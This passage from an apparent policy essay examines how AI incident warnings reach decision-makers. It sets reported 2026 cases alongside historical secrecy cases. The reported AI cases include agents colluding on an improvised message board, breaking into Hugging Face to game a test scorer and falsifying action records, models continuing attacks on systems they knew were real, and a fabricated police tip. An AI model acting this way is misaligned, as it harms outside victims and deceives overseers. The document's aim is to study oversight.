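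| Claude Mythos 5 in British government tests | By 4 August | — | The government ran the tests | 4 August | The testers' report |
| Anthropic's models submit US visa forms | May and August (accounts differ on the year) | During a review begun in July | 8 October | By 10 October | Anthropic's own review |

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published *Security incident disclosure*. It describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not know who was running them or which model they used, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

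OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led staff to investigate the company's own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

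In its first admission, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been trying to obtain the solutions to a hacking test and that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but it did not mention that staff had seen warning signs in May. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dodged journalists' questions about the attack. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts at four other services. It published the technical report on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

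### Warning signs inside OpenAI

That report showed OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity during a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

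OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response were not aware of the message board or of its significance. The team that saw the agent in May had about six weeks to reach them, and no clearance rule kept the two groups apart, but the warning was still lost. Ordinary disorganization was enough to cause this failure, though a need-to-know rule could have made it more likely.

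OpenAI has since clarified when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. A classified project could adopt the same rules and monitoring. Both would help warnings reach someone with the power to act, because they rely less on one busy person persuading another.

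### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let outsiders study what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research agreed on terms with the company on 29 July. They worked at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presented their findings and came out on the same day as OpenAI's own account. METR took no payment, but the investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

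The investigators had unusually good evidence. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and unedited reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, the company invited them back and provided a much broader one. They estimate that they eventually received slightly more than 90% of the agents' message board activity from 7 to 13 July.

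The investigators had less control over the terms. They could not run the main model involved, to which OpenAI had restricted access, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could remove any nonpublic information from their report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. METR nevertheless states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

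The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident and how training had produced the behavior. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for investigations of such incidents to look for root causes too, which METR thought might take weeks or months. The exclusions matter because almost everything the public knows about what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, and whom they told, comes from OpenAI. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication and did not check its claims.

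METR also admits that its staff knew a damaging report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The staff stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need other labs' permission for future work have some reason to be lenient.

### What the agents did

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on the message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test.

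Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents kept looking for a way to make the automatic scorer record a success. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to get the solutions. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

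Agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. Most joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. A few refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical."

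The agents also falsified records of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR could not rule out better-hidden changes. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They caught several of its mistakes and could not be sure it had never misled them.

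This is a problem for anyone whose warning depends on logs, including the imagined engineer. A skeptical manager could reasonably ask whether her records were complete, and she would need other people's help to find out. In a compartmented program, very few people may be able to help.

### Breaches that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims the company had reached had not detected the break-ins.

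The breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that a target was real and continued to attack it. Claude Mythos 5 noticed that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its target was real.

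Anthropic later expanded the search to 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in total, all in the same partner's tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, in addition to the system cards that describe its tests of each model.

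The incidents became public through a chain of disclosures over two weeks. Hugging Face announced an attack, OpenAI recognized its own agents, and Anthropic looked for similar cases and found some. Before that, Anthropic had missed the earliest breach for about three months, even though it had the transcripts.

### Late notice to police and governments

Outsiders waited longer to hear about less serious incidents. During a test on 18 July, a Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the message, but the company still took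 nine days to make a simple notification.

Anthropic's models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which did not process any of them. Reports disagree on the dates. MeriTalk, citing the *New York Times*, places all 20 between May and August 2026, and HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* also gives 2026 for both months, but PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025. The department waited about two to five months for an explanation if the 2026 dates are correct, or more than a year for most of the applications if PJ Media's date is.

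Anthropic published an account of such incidents but did not name the agency that received one of the forms. The State Department itself supplied the number of visa applications. HuffPost reports that the company responded by cutting off live internet access for all internal tests until it could show that its monitoring worked.

The Australian government similarly learned of the incident involving its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. Google confirmed its May incident only in September, after the press had reported it. Labs operating without classification were thus often slow to inform the people affected, including governments. The Trump administration says it wants to fix this with a federal reporting process.

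### A government institute that published

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during AISI's hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the internet access was intentional this time, but the model was again running without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic began an in-depth analysis of the incident alongside its own three.

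METR cites AISI's report when noting that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, which makes OpenAI's problem seem less likely to be peculiar to one model. AISI also publishes results about what models can do, and OpenAI referred to AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol when explaining why an attack like the one on Hugging Face had become possible.

A government tester such as Britain's AISI can therefore name a model, report that the model exceeded its limits and continue to work in a sensitive field. In the same months, CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, was under orders not to publish its assessments. The British example suggests that CAISI's silence was a policy choice, not an unavoidable part of government testing. But AISI could have left many other incidents unpublished, and it may find it easier to report a model's behavior on the open internet than a weakness that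 an attacker could use.

### If the work had been classified

The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have become public even if the project had been classified. Hugging Face had no duty to keep the government's secrets, and it announced the attack before it knew who was responsible. It might have traced the agents to OpenAI through the server name in its records. But OpenAI's staff confirmed the link by checking stolen credentials with Hugging Face, and on a classified project they would have needed permission to do so. The warning signs from May and June would probably have stayed secret because they came from inside the company. The three outside investigators could have read a transcript only if they had clearances and a need to know.

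Anthropic's breaches might never have become public. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so disclosure depended on its decision to search its records and tell them. On a secret project, officials would have had to approve that decision. They could have protected the victims by warning them to change their passwords, without telling them or the public that an AI model had broken in. If OpenAI's role had also stayed secret, Anthropic might not have begun its search when it did.

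The police would have had little chance of identifying the false tip on their own. The case of the visa forms is less clear, because Anthropic could have reported them to another part of the government through a classified channel, perhaps sooner than it did. The public would then have depended on the State Department to disclose them. Telling Australia about the Medicare incident would have required approval to share the information with a foreign government. If the press's sources on Google were employees with access to the secret work, they would have had to risk prosecution.

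AISI's finding would have been the easiest to conceal, because it came from the government's own test and officials could have classified the whole test, including the result. The imagined engineer's discovery would also be easy to conceal, since it would leave no stolen credentials or strange forms for an outsider to find.

Classification might have helped senior officials, although the public would have learned less. There is no public evidence that these officials knew about OpenAI's warning signs before July, and a classified contract with a strict reporting duty could have alerted them in May.

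The table cannot show how often labs suppress such findings, because it contains only incidents that became public. It is also weighted toward incidents outside the lab. Labs publish some internal findings in system cards, but they choose what to include and when. The table also depends on how much each lab searched. Three of the seven entries come from Anthropic's review of its own transcripts, and a lab that had never done such a review could have had just as many incidents without appearing in the table.

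## Whether warnings in secret programs reached senior decision-makers

The US government has run secret weapons and intelligence programs since the Second World War. Enough of their records are now public to trace some warnings from the people who raised them to the officials who could act. The four cases examined here are among the most famous and are not a random sample, so they can show how secrecy weakens a warning but not how often this happens.

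### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked the others whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, one of the group, describes what happened next in a 1991 interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

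J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", and he recalls that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. The calculation took Bethe about an hour, according to a Los Alamos scientist whom Spivey quotes on that laboratory's website.

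Secrecy did not slow Teller's warning that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He raised it with people who could check it, and Oppenheimer told Compton about it directly. Bethe does not mention anyone telling the secretary of war or the president.

Compton heard the warning but, according to Bethe, never saw Bethe's reassuring calculations or the much better ones that Emil Konopinski later made at Los Alamos. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the first test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of disaster at all. Fourteen years after the test, the public still had no agreed account of how large the project's leaders had thought the risk was.

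Bethe told Horgan he had been completely certain that ignition was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) are more cautious in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, pointing out that the physicists could not rule it out because nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. Compton and Oppenheimer had concluded in 1942 that the question needed more experiments, but these had not been done when the army tested the bomb in July 1945.

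A year later Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report, LA-602. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei produce energy with the rate at which hot electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and a fire could spread only if it fell below one.

Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as treating nuclei that came into contact as certain to react. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They also calculated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters to heat enough air, and that a further kind of energy loss would then stop the reaction. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread,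 but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

That work began in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Alexander Zucker, a young scientist who took some of the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. Their results showed that fusion was even less likely than LA-602 had assumed. But people who do not know the purpose of a measurement will find it hard to notice that a different one would be more useful.

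The main failure here was that secrecy narrowed the review. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but notes that wartime secrecy ruled out any external check. The people checking also wanted the bomb to work. Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as the reason for concern. Los Alamos scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the form they were relying on, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. They had spent longer on that calculation than on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they knew more about the physics involved.

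Some invented figures show why outside review matters even when the experts are probably right. Suppose that one in 1,000 calculations of this quality contains a serious error, and that the danger is real in one in 100 of the cases with an error. The risk is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is about 30 times the odds Compton reportedly accepted. If independent reviewers would catch nine out of ten errors, a calculation that passed their review would leave a risk of about one in a million. Bethe's result was correct, but a president who had wanted to know how far to trust it could not have asked anyone outside the project.

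### The petition that Truman never saw

After Germany's defeat in May 1945, some scientists at the Chicago laboratory began to question the use of the bomb against Japan. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race hard to avoid, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Compton took the Franck Report to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, with a covering note that criticized it for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. There is no firm evidence that Stimson read the report.

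The Franck Report's idea of a demonstration got a hearing, but only from physicists who were building the bomb. Stimson asked four of the project's leading physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, to consider it. Richard Rhodes recounts in his introduction to Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that they spent a June weekend on the question and reported that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

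Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, then tried to reach President Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 co-signers asked Truman to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before using the bomb and to consider the danger of an arms race.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army officer on the project, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, at most five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. Truman was still in Europe. Stimson's assistant filed the petition as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

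The delay that kept the petition from Truman was deliberate. According to the museum, Groves and the military made every effort to keep it from him because they thought such interference endangered the project and its secrecy. Groves also disliked Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser while Szilard was gathering support. News of the successful bomb test reached Stimson in Germany the same day, so wartime communications don't explain the petition's slow route.

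The petition might well have changed nothing, because most of the people Truman relied on favored using the bomb. Some scientists agreed with them. Teller refused to sign because he thought use in combat might be the best way to show the public how terrible the next war would be.

Szilard's petition also warned about the use of a weapon that worked. Groves would certainly have wanted to know about a technical fault that might make the bomb fail. So neither the petition nor the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials would suppress evidence of a misaligned model. But a misalignment warning is most useful when it comes with advice to stop using the model, and that advice would be as unwelcome as Szilard's.

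Two other Allied physicists got further by going outside the usual channels. Niels Bohr wanted to bring in the Soviet Union as a partner in the project to prevent an arms race. He was famous enough to reach President Roosevelt, who saw merit in the idea and sent him to Churchill, who dismissed it. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British program, flew to the United States to find out why the American committee had ignored the British report of 1941. According to Ord, he found that its head, Lyman Briggs, had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results himself, and the two pressed the case in Washington. Briggs had held the report for five months, but he had no authority over Oliphant and could not stop him from taking the results to others.

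### Sixteen years to ground a missile

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through several arming steps as it came down by parachute. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memo. He concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. The public knew about the crash from the start but could not read Jones's memo until 2013.

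In the early 1970s Robert Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, became convinced that heat or stray electricity in an accident could defeat the safety devices in many older weapons. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to recommend that the government retire or refit the weapons and restrict their use on alert aircraft in the meantime.

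Senior engineers at the responsible laboratory sent this warning to the agency that owned the warheads. It had some effect, because new weapons with better protection began to enter service in 1977. But the military preferred to spend money on new weapons rather than on refitting older ones, and bombers continued to stand on alert with the older weapons.

In 1990, Congress asked three outside physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the matter. Their report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), says that recent concerns had led the government to take immediate steps, including temporarily removing a short-range nuclear missile, the SRAM-A, from bombers on alert. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered the removal in June 1990, almost sixteen years after Fowler's letter. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in the mid-1990s, found that the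 panel's concerns had mostly been resolved by then, about two decades after the letter, partly because the government had retired older weapons.

Secrecy does not explain all of that delay, because officials knew what the engineers thought and judged the cost too high. Their judgment had some basis. In 1990 Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist whom a congressional committee chairman had asked for advice, wrote in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the weapons' nuclear safety record had been perfect. No American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion in 45 years.

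A perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would still have been

0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. Accident reports like Jones's contained much better evidence about the danger, but few people could read them. Secrecy meant that the military could weigh the risk against its budget without having to defend the choice to Congress or the public. Once it did have to, it acted within months. The published findings also helped an ally. By November 1991, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, Britain was reviewing the safety of its own weapons in the light of the Drell panel's report.

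The imagined engineer would be in a position similar to Peurifoy's. Peurifoy had test evidence of a hidden fault in a product the military was already using, and his employer supported him. Even so, the people he warned could postpone the fix for as long as nothing went wrong.

### A dissent on the president's desk

The warning about Iraq's aluminum tubes quickly reached the president. The intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment on Iraq's weapons, in about three weeks instead of the usual months, and completed it in October 2002. According to a federal commission's *Case Study* of the affair, the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade.

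Much of the argument depended on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) recounts that Vice President Cheney had called them "irrefutable evidence" in September. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, disagreed. So did the State Department's intelligence bureau, which thought it far more likely that the tubes were for artillery rockets.

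The CIA (2003) explained that the estimate process lets individual agencies register their dissent, and both departments did so. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, found that President Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate in early October. According to Mother Jones, it stated that the two departments' intelligence offices "believe that the tubes more likely are intended for conventional weapons". Barstow and colleagues report that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, also said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration.

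This is good evidence that a classified channel can deliver bad news to senior decision-makers. The dissenters did not have to leak anything, and the summary preserved their main point. The president still cited the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program in his January 2003 State of the Union address, without mentioning the disagreement. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted the program, and investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

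The best-qualified experts on the tubes were in the minority, but a president reading one page could easily miss this, because a count of agencies gives every agency's opinion equal weight. Bush could reasonably have believed the majority. The engineer's warning might be discounted in the same way if a summary reported only that most testers thought the model was safe and one disagreed. The president's staff would also need to know that she was the only tester who had disguised her tests.

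The public received a distorted version of the estimate. Agencies gave Congress a 28-page public paper on 4 October, while the classified estimate was 90 pages, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. The public paper said that some specialists, whom it did not identify, thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two documents and found that phrases such as "most analysts assess" had replaced disagreements between whole agencies. The public paper also omitted a box showing how confident the agencies were in their main judgments, so readers could not see that the agencies had "low confidence" in at least one of their assessments.

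Some of these cuts are hard to justify on security grounds. Iraq would have learned little from the Energy Department's doubts about the centrifuge theory, since it knew what the tubes were for. The White House released parts of the estimate, including the State Department's dissent, on 18 July 2003, more than nine months after the agencies finished it and about four months after the invasion. Representative King (2003), defending the president, had these excerpts printed in the Congressional Record as proof of the agencies' consensus, even though they included the dissent.

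### Challenger, an unclassified failure

A warning can also stop well below senior decision-makers in a program that is not secret, as happened before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would fail in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers six months earlier of a possible catastrophe.

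In a conference call, NASA managers challenged the Thiokol engineers' advice not to launch. Thiokol's managers then conferred without NASA, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died. A presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' original recommendation or the recent history of problems with the seals.

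Managers under schedule pressure turned a clear objection into an approval, and the people above them saw only the approval, even though nobody in this case lacked a clearance. The imagined engineer's team lead and managers could do the same on an open project. Briggs's shelving of the British report is the closest of the failures described here to ordinary bureaucracy, although secrecy also meant that few people knew the report existed.

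The two cases differed mainly in what happened afterward. The engineers described their objections to the commission within weeks, and it published its report in June, a little over four months after the accident. NASA redesigned the joint before it flew another shuttle. Jones, by contrast, wrote his memo eight years after the Goldsboro crash, and it stayed secret for another 44. The comparison is not quite fair, because millions of people saw Challenger destroyed and the Goldsboro bomb did not explode. But near misses are the least harmful way for the people running a program to learn, and they are also the easiest events to keep secret.

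### What secrecy added

Secrecy made it easier for officials to do what they already wanted. Groves could present his resistance to Szilard as a matter of security, and the military could put off an expensive repair without a public argument. But secrecy rarely stopped a warning by itself. No rule prevented Groves from forwarding the petition promptly, and the dissent on the tubes reached the president through the classified system.

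Secrecy more consistently made claims harder to check. Only a small group could examine the argument about the atmosphere or the evidence on warhead safety, and the public could not see which experts doubted the case against Iraq. A program can avoid some of this without publishing anything. Serber repeats a rumor that Gregory Breit, who led the bomb-design work before Oppenheimer, had produced estimates that were wrong by orders of magnitude, and says Breit kept everything very secret. Oppenheimer later persuaded the army that scientists at Los Alamos needed to discuss the whole project with one another. They lived behind barbed wire and could not easily leave, but even a newcomer could question anyone's calculation.

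### How AI differs from bombs and boosters

Ord cautioned that the atomic bomb is only a rough guide to the dangers of a new technology. He expected AI development to involve more companies and, without a world war, perhaps less of an arms race. Having more companies could help corroborate a warning, because experts at rival companies might find the same fault in their own models. In 1945, nearly everyone who understood the bomb worked for the same few governments.

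A larger difference is that the question about the atmosphere had a definite answer, and physicists could approach it by assuming the worst and showing that the fire still went out. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an AI model is deceiving its testers. A review by eight people was risky in 1942, but it would be much riskier when qualified researchers can look at the same logs and disagree.

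Nuclear weapons and rocket seals do not react to being tested. Sandia's engineers could heat a component and expect a similar one to behave the same way in a burning aircraft. An AI model that recognizes tests may behave differently during them, so its clean record would give officials even more false reassurance than the weapons' 45 years without an accidental explosion.

Peurifoy's warning was still useful after sixteen years because the same weapons were still in service. But labs now replace their leading models within months. A warning that took even one year to reach the president might concern a model that nobody still used, while its successor, perhaps with the same fault, was already in use.

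## Whether Congress was told

Congress funds secret projects and can end them by withholding money. The people who run them therefore usually have to tell someone in Congress something about the work, but since the Second World War they have often told only a few members, who could do little with the information.

### Paying for the atomic bomb

At first the army did not ask Congress for money to build the bomb. According to Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), it used money that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production", a budget line for speeding up arms manufacture. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead and wanted more money than they could divert. That year Congress approved $800 million for the bomb under the same heading. The *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, who wrote an article on the secret funding, recalls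 in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that she searched the debates and found nobody who questioned it.

Only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew that the $800 million was for the atomic bomb. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organizer, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed the Senate's party leaders and two senators who dealt with military spending.

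Officials planned these meetings to win agreement. Marshall impressed the House leaders, and Stimson complained in his diary that Marshall could not come to the Senate meeting. One senator got a telephone call an hour beforehand telling him not to let his staff know where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard of fission. These men could hardly have judged whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even if someone had mentioned the question. They agreed to the secret and helped keep it, telling other members, according to the National Constitution Center, that the spending was part of the war effort and beyond questioning.

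Senator Harry Truman nearly found out about the Manhattan Project in June 1943, when his committee investigating waste in war production began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* recounts that General Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

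The most persistent questioner was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who visited military sites at his own expense to look for waste. Groves later recalled advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman away from the project's Tennessee site, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In February 1945 Engel threatened to demand an investigation. By then the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and members were hearing rumors about it from constituents. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Engel and two colleagues at a meeting that the project was the country's most important secret and that he did not know its nature himself. If that was true, Patterson could not have explained a technical danger to a member who asked about one.

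Engel wanted to know the cost of land, roads and housing, which any member could compare with ordinary prices. Patterson recommended giving him a rough breakdown, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose a few especially discreet members to tour the main sites. Engel and several others eventually visited the Tennessee site. Groves claimed they were so impressed that they asked whether it needed more money, although Edmondson advises caution about Groves's stories.

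None of these accounts mentions anyone telling Congress about the scientists' doubts. The army told members as much as it needed to keep the money coming. Members asked about waste, but those questions did not uncover the scientific disputes.

### A committee with a right to know

After the war Congress gave itself a much stronger position. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required all other agencies to give the committee any information it requested about their atomic work.

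The 1946 duty required officials to volunteer information, including facts that a committee under an ordinary arrangement would not have known to ask about. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee's other advantages. It usually had about 20 staff members, when the law limited most committees to ten, and it could borrow the commission's own experts. It also insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. From 1951, for example, the commission had to wait 30 days before giving other countries secret atomic data.

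Senator Stuart Symington's experience suggests that the duty to inform the Joint Committee gave its members information that other senators did not get. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it had placed weapons overseas. He found out after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

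The committee also acted on at least one serious hazard. In late 1960 some of its members toured American nuclear weapons in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, and found some on allied aircraft with very little to stop an unauthorized person from using them. They reported this to President Kennedy in early 1961. In 1962 he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe so that no one could arm them without a code. The members had access to the bases, brought someone who understood the weapons, and reported to the president within months.

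But the committee also wanted nuclear power to succeed. Scholars quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought this "positive sense of mission" was its defining feature. One member complained in 1960 that he could not always tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, the navy's champion of nuclear submarines, had over the committee. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

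This closeness mattered more because the committee had little competition. Other committees could not see the secret data, few other members knew much about the subject, and the House and Senate usually received one agreed bill instead of two competing ones. The committee eased the problem of officials withholding information from Congress, but it also narrowed review within Congress, so a member who doubted its judgment about a reactor or a warhead had almost nobody else to ask.

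The duty to inform also did not guarantee a remedy. The Joint Committee still had its legal right to be informed when the Sandia engineers' warning about unsafe warheads went to the commission in November 1974, but the military kept some of the weapons on alert for almost sixteen more years. By 1974, however, the committee was losing its influence, and Congress abolished it in 1977 as concern grew about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress kept the duty but required the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to inform the ordinary committees instead.

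In the 1950s, Senator Mike Mansfield wanted a committee for the CIA similar to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The CIA objected in *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* that the committee would have too little legislation to occupy it, so its staff would be left to review the agency's plans and operations continually. Such review seems useful for preventing warnings from being lost. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the Joint Committee as one model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt it.

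A modern version for AI would be weaker in two respects. The Joint Committee's power came partly from laws that let Congress block some executive decisions without passing a new statute. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of veto in 1983. The committee also supervised an agency that controlled most of the country's nuclear work. Today the labs have most of the evidence about AI models, so a reporting duty that bound only agencies would not cover anything a lab had not told those agencies.

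### Who hears about secret programs now

Under the National Security Act, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. The quoted phrase comes from the atomic energy law. There is an exception for covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without acknowledging its role. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

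These leaders generally hear such briefings without staff and may not discuss them with colleagues. Since 2010 the president has had to give the other members of the two committees at least a general description of the matter. After 180 days he must either let them see the full notice or explain why he is still withholding it.

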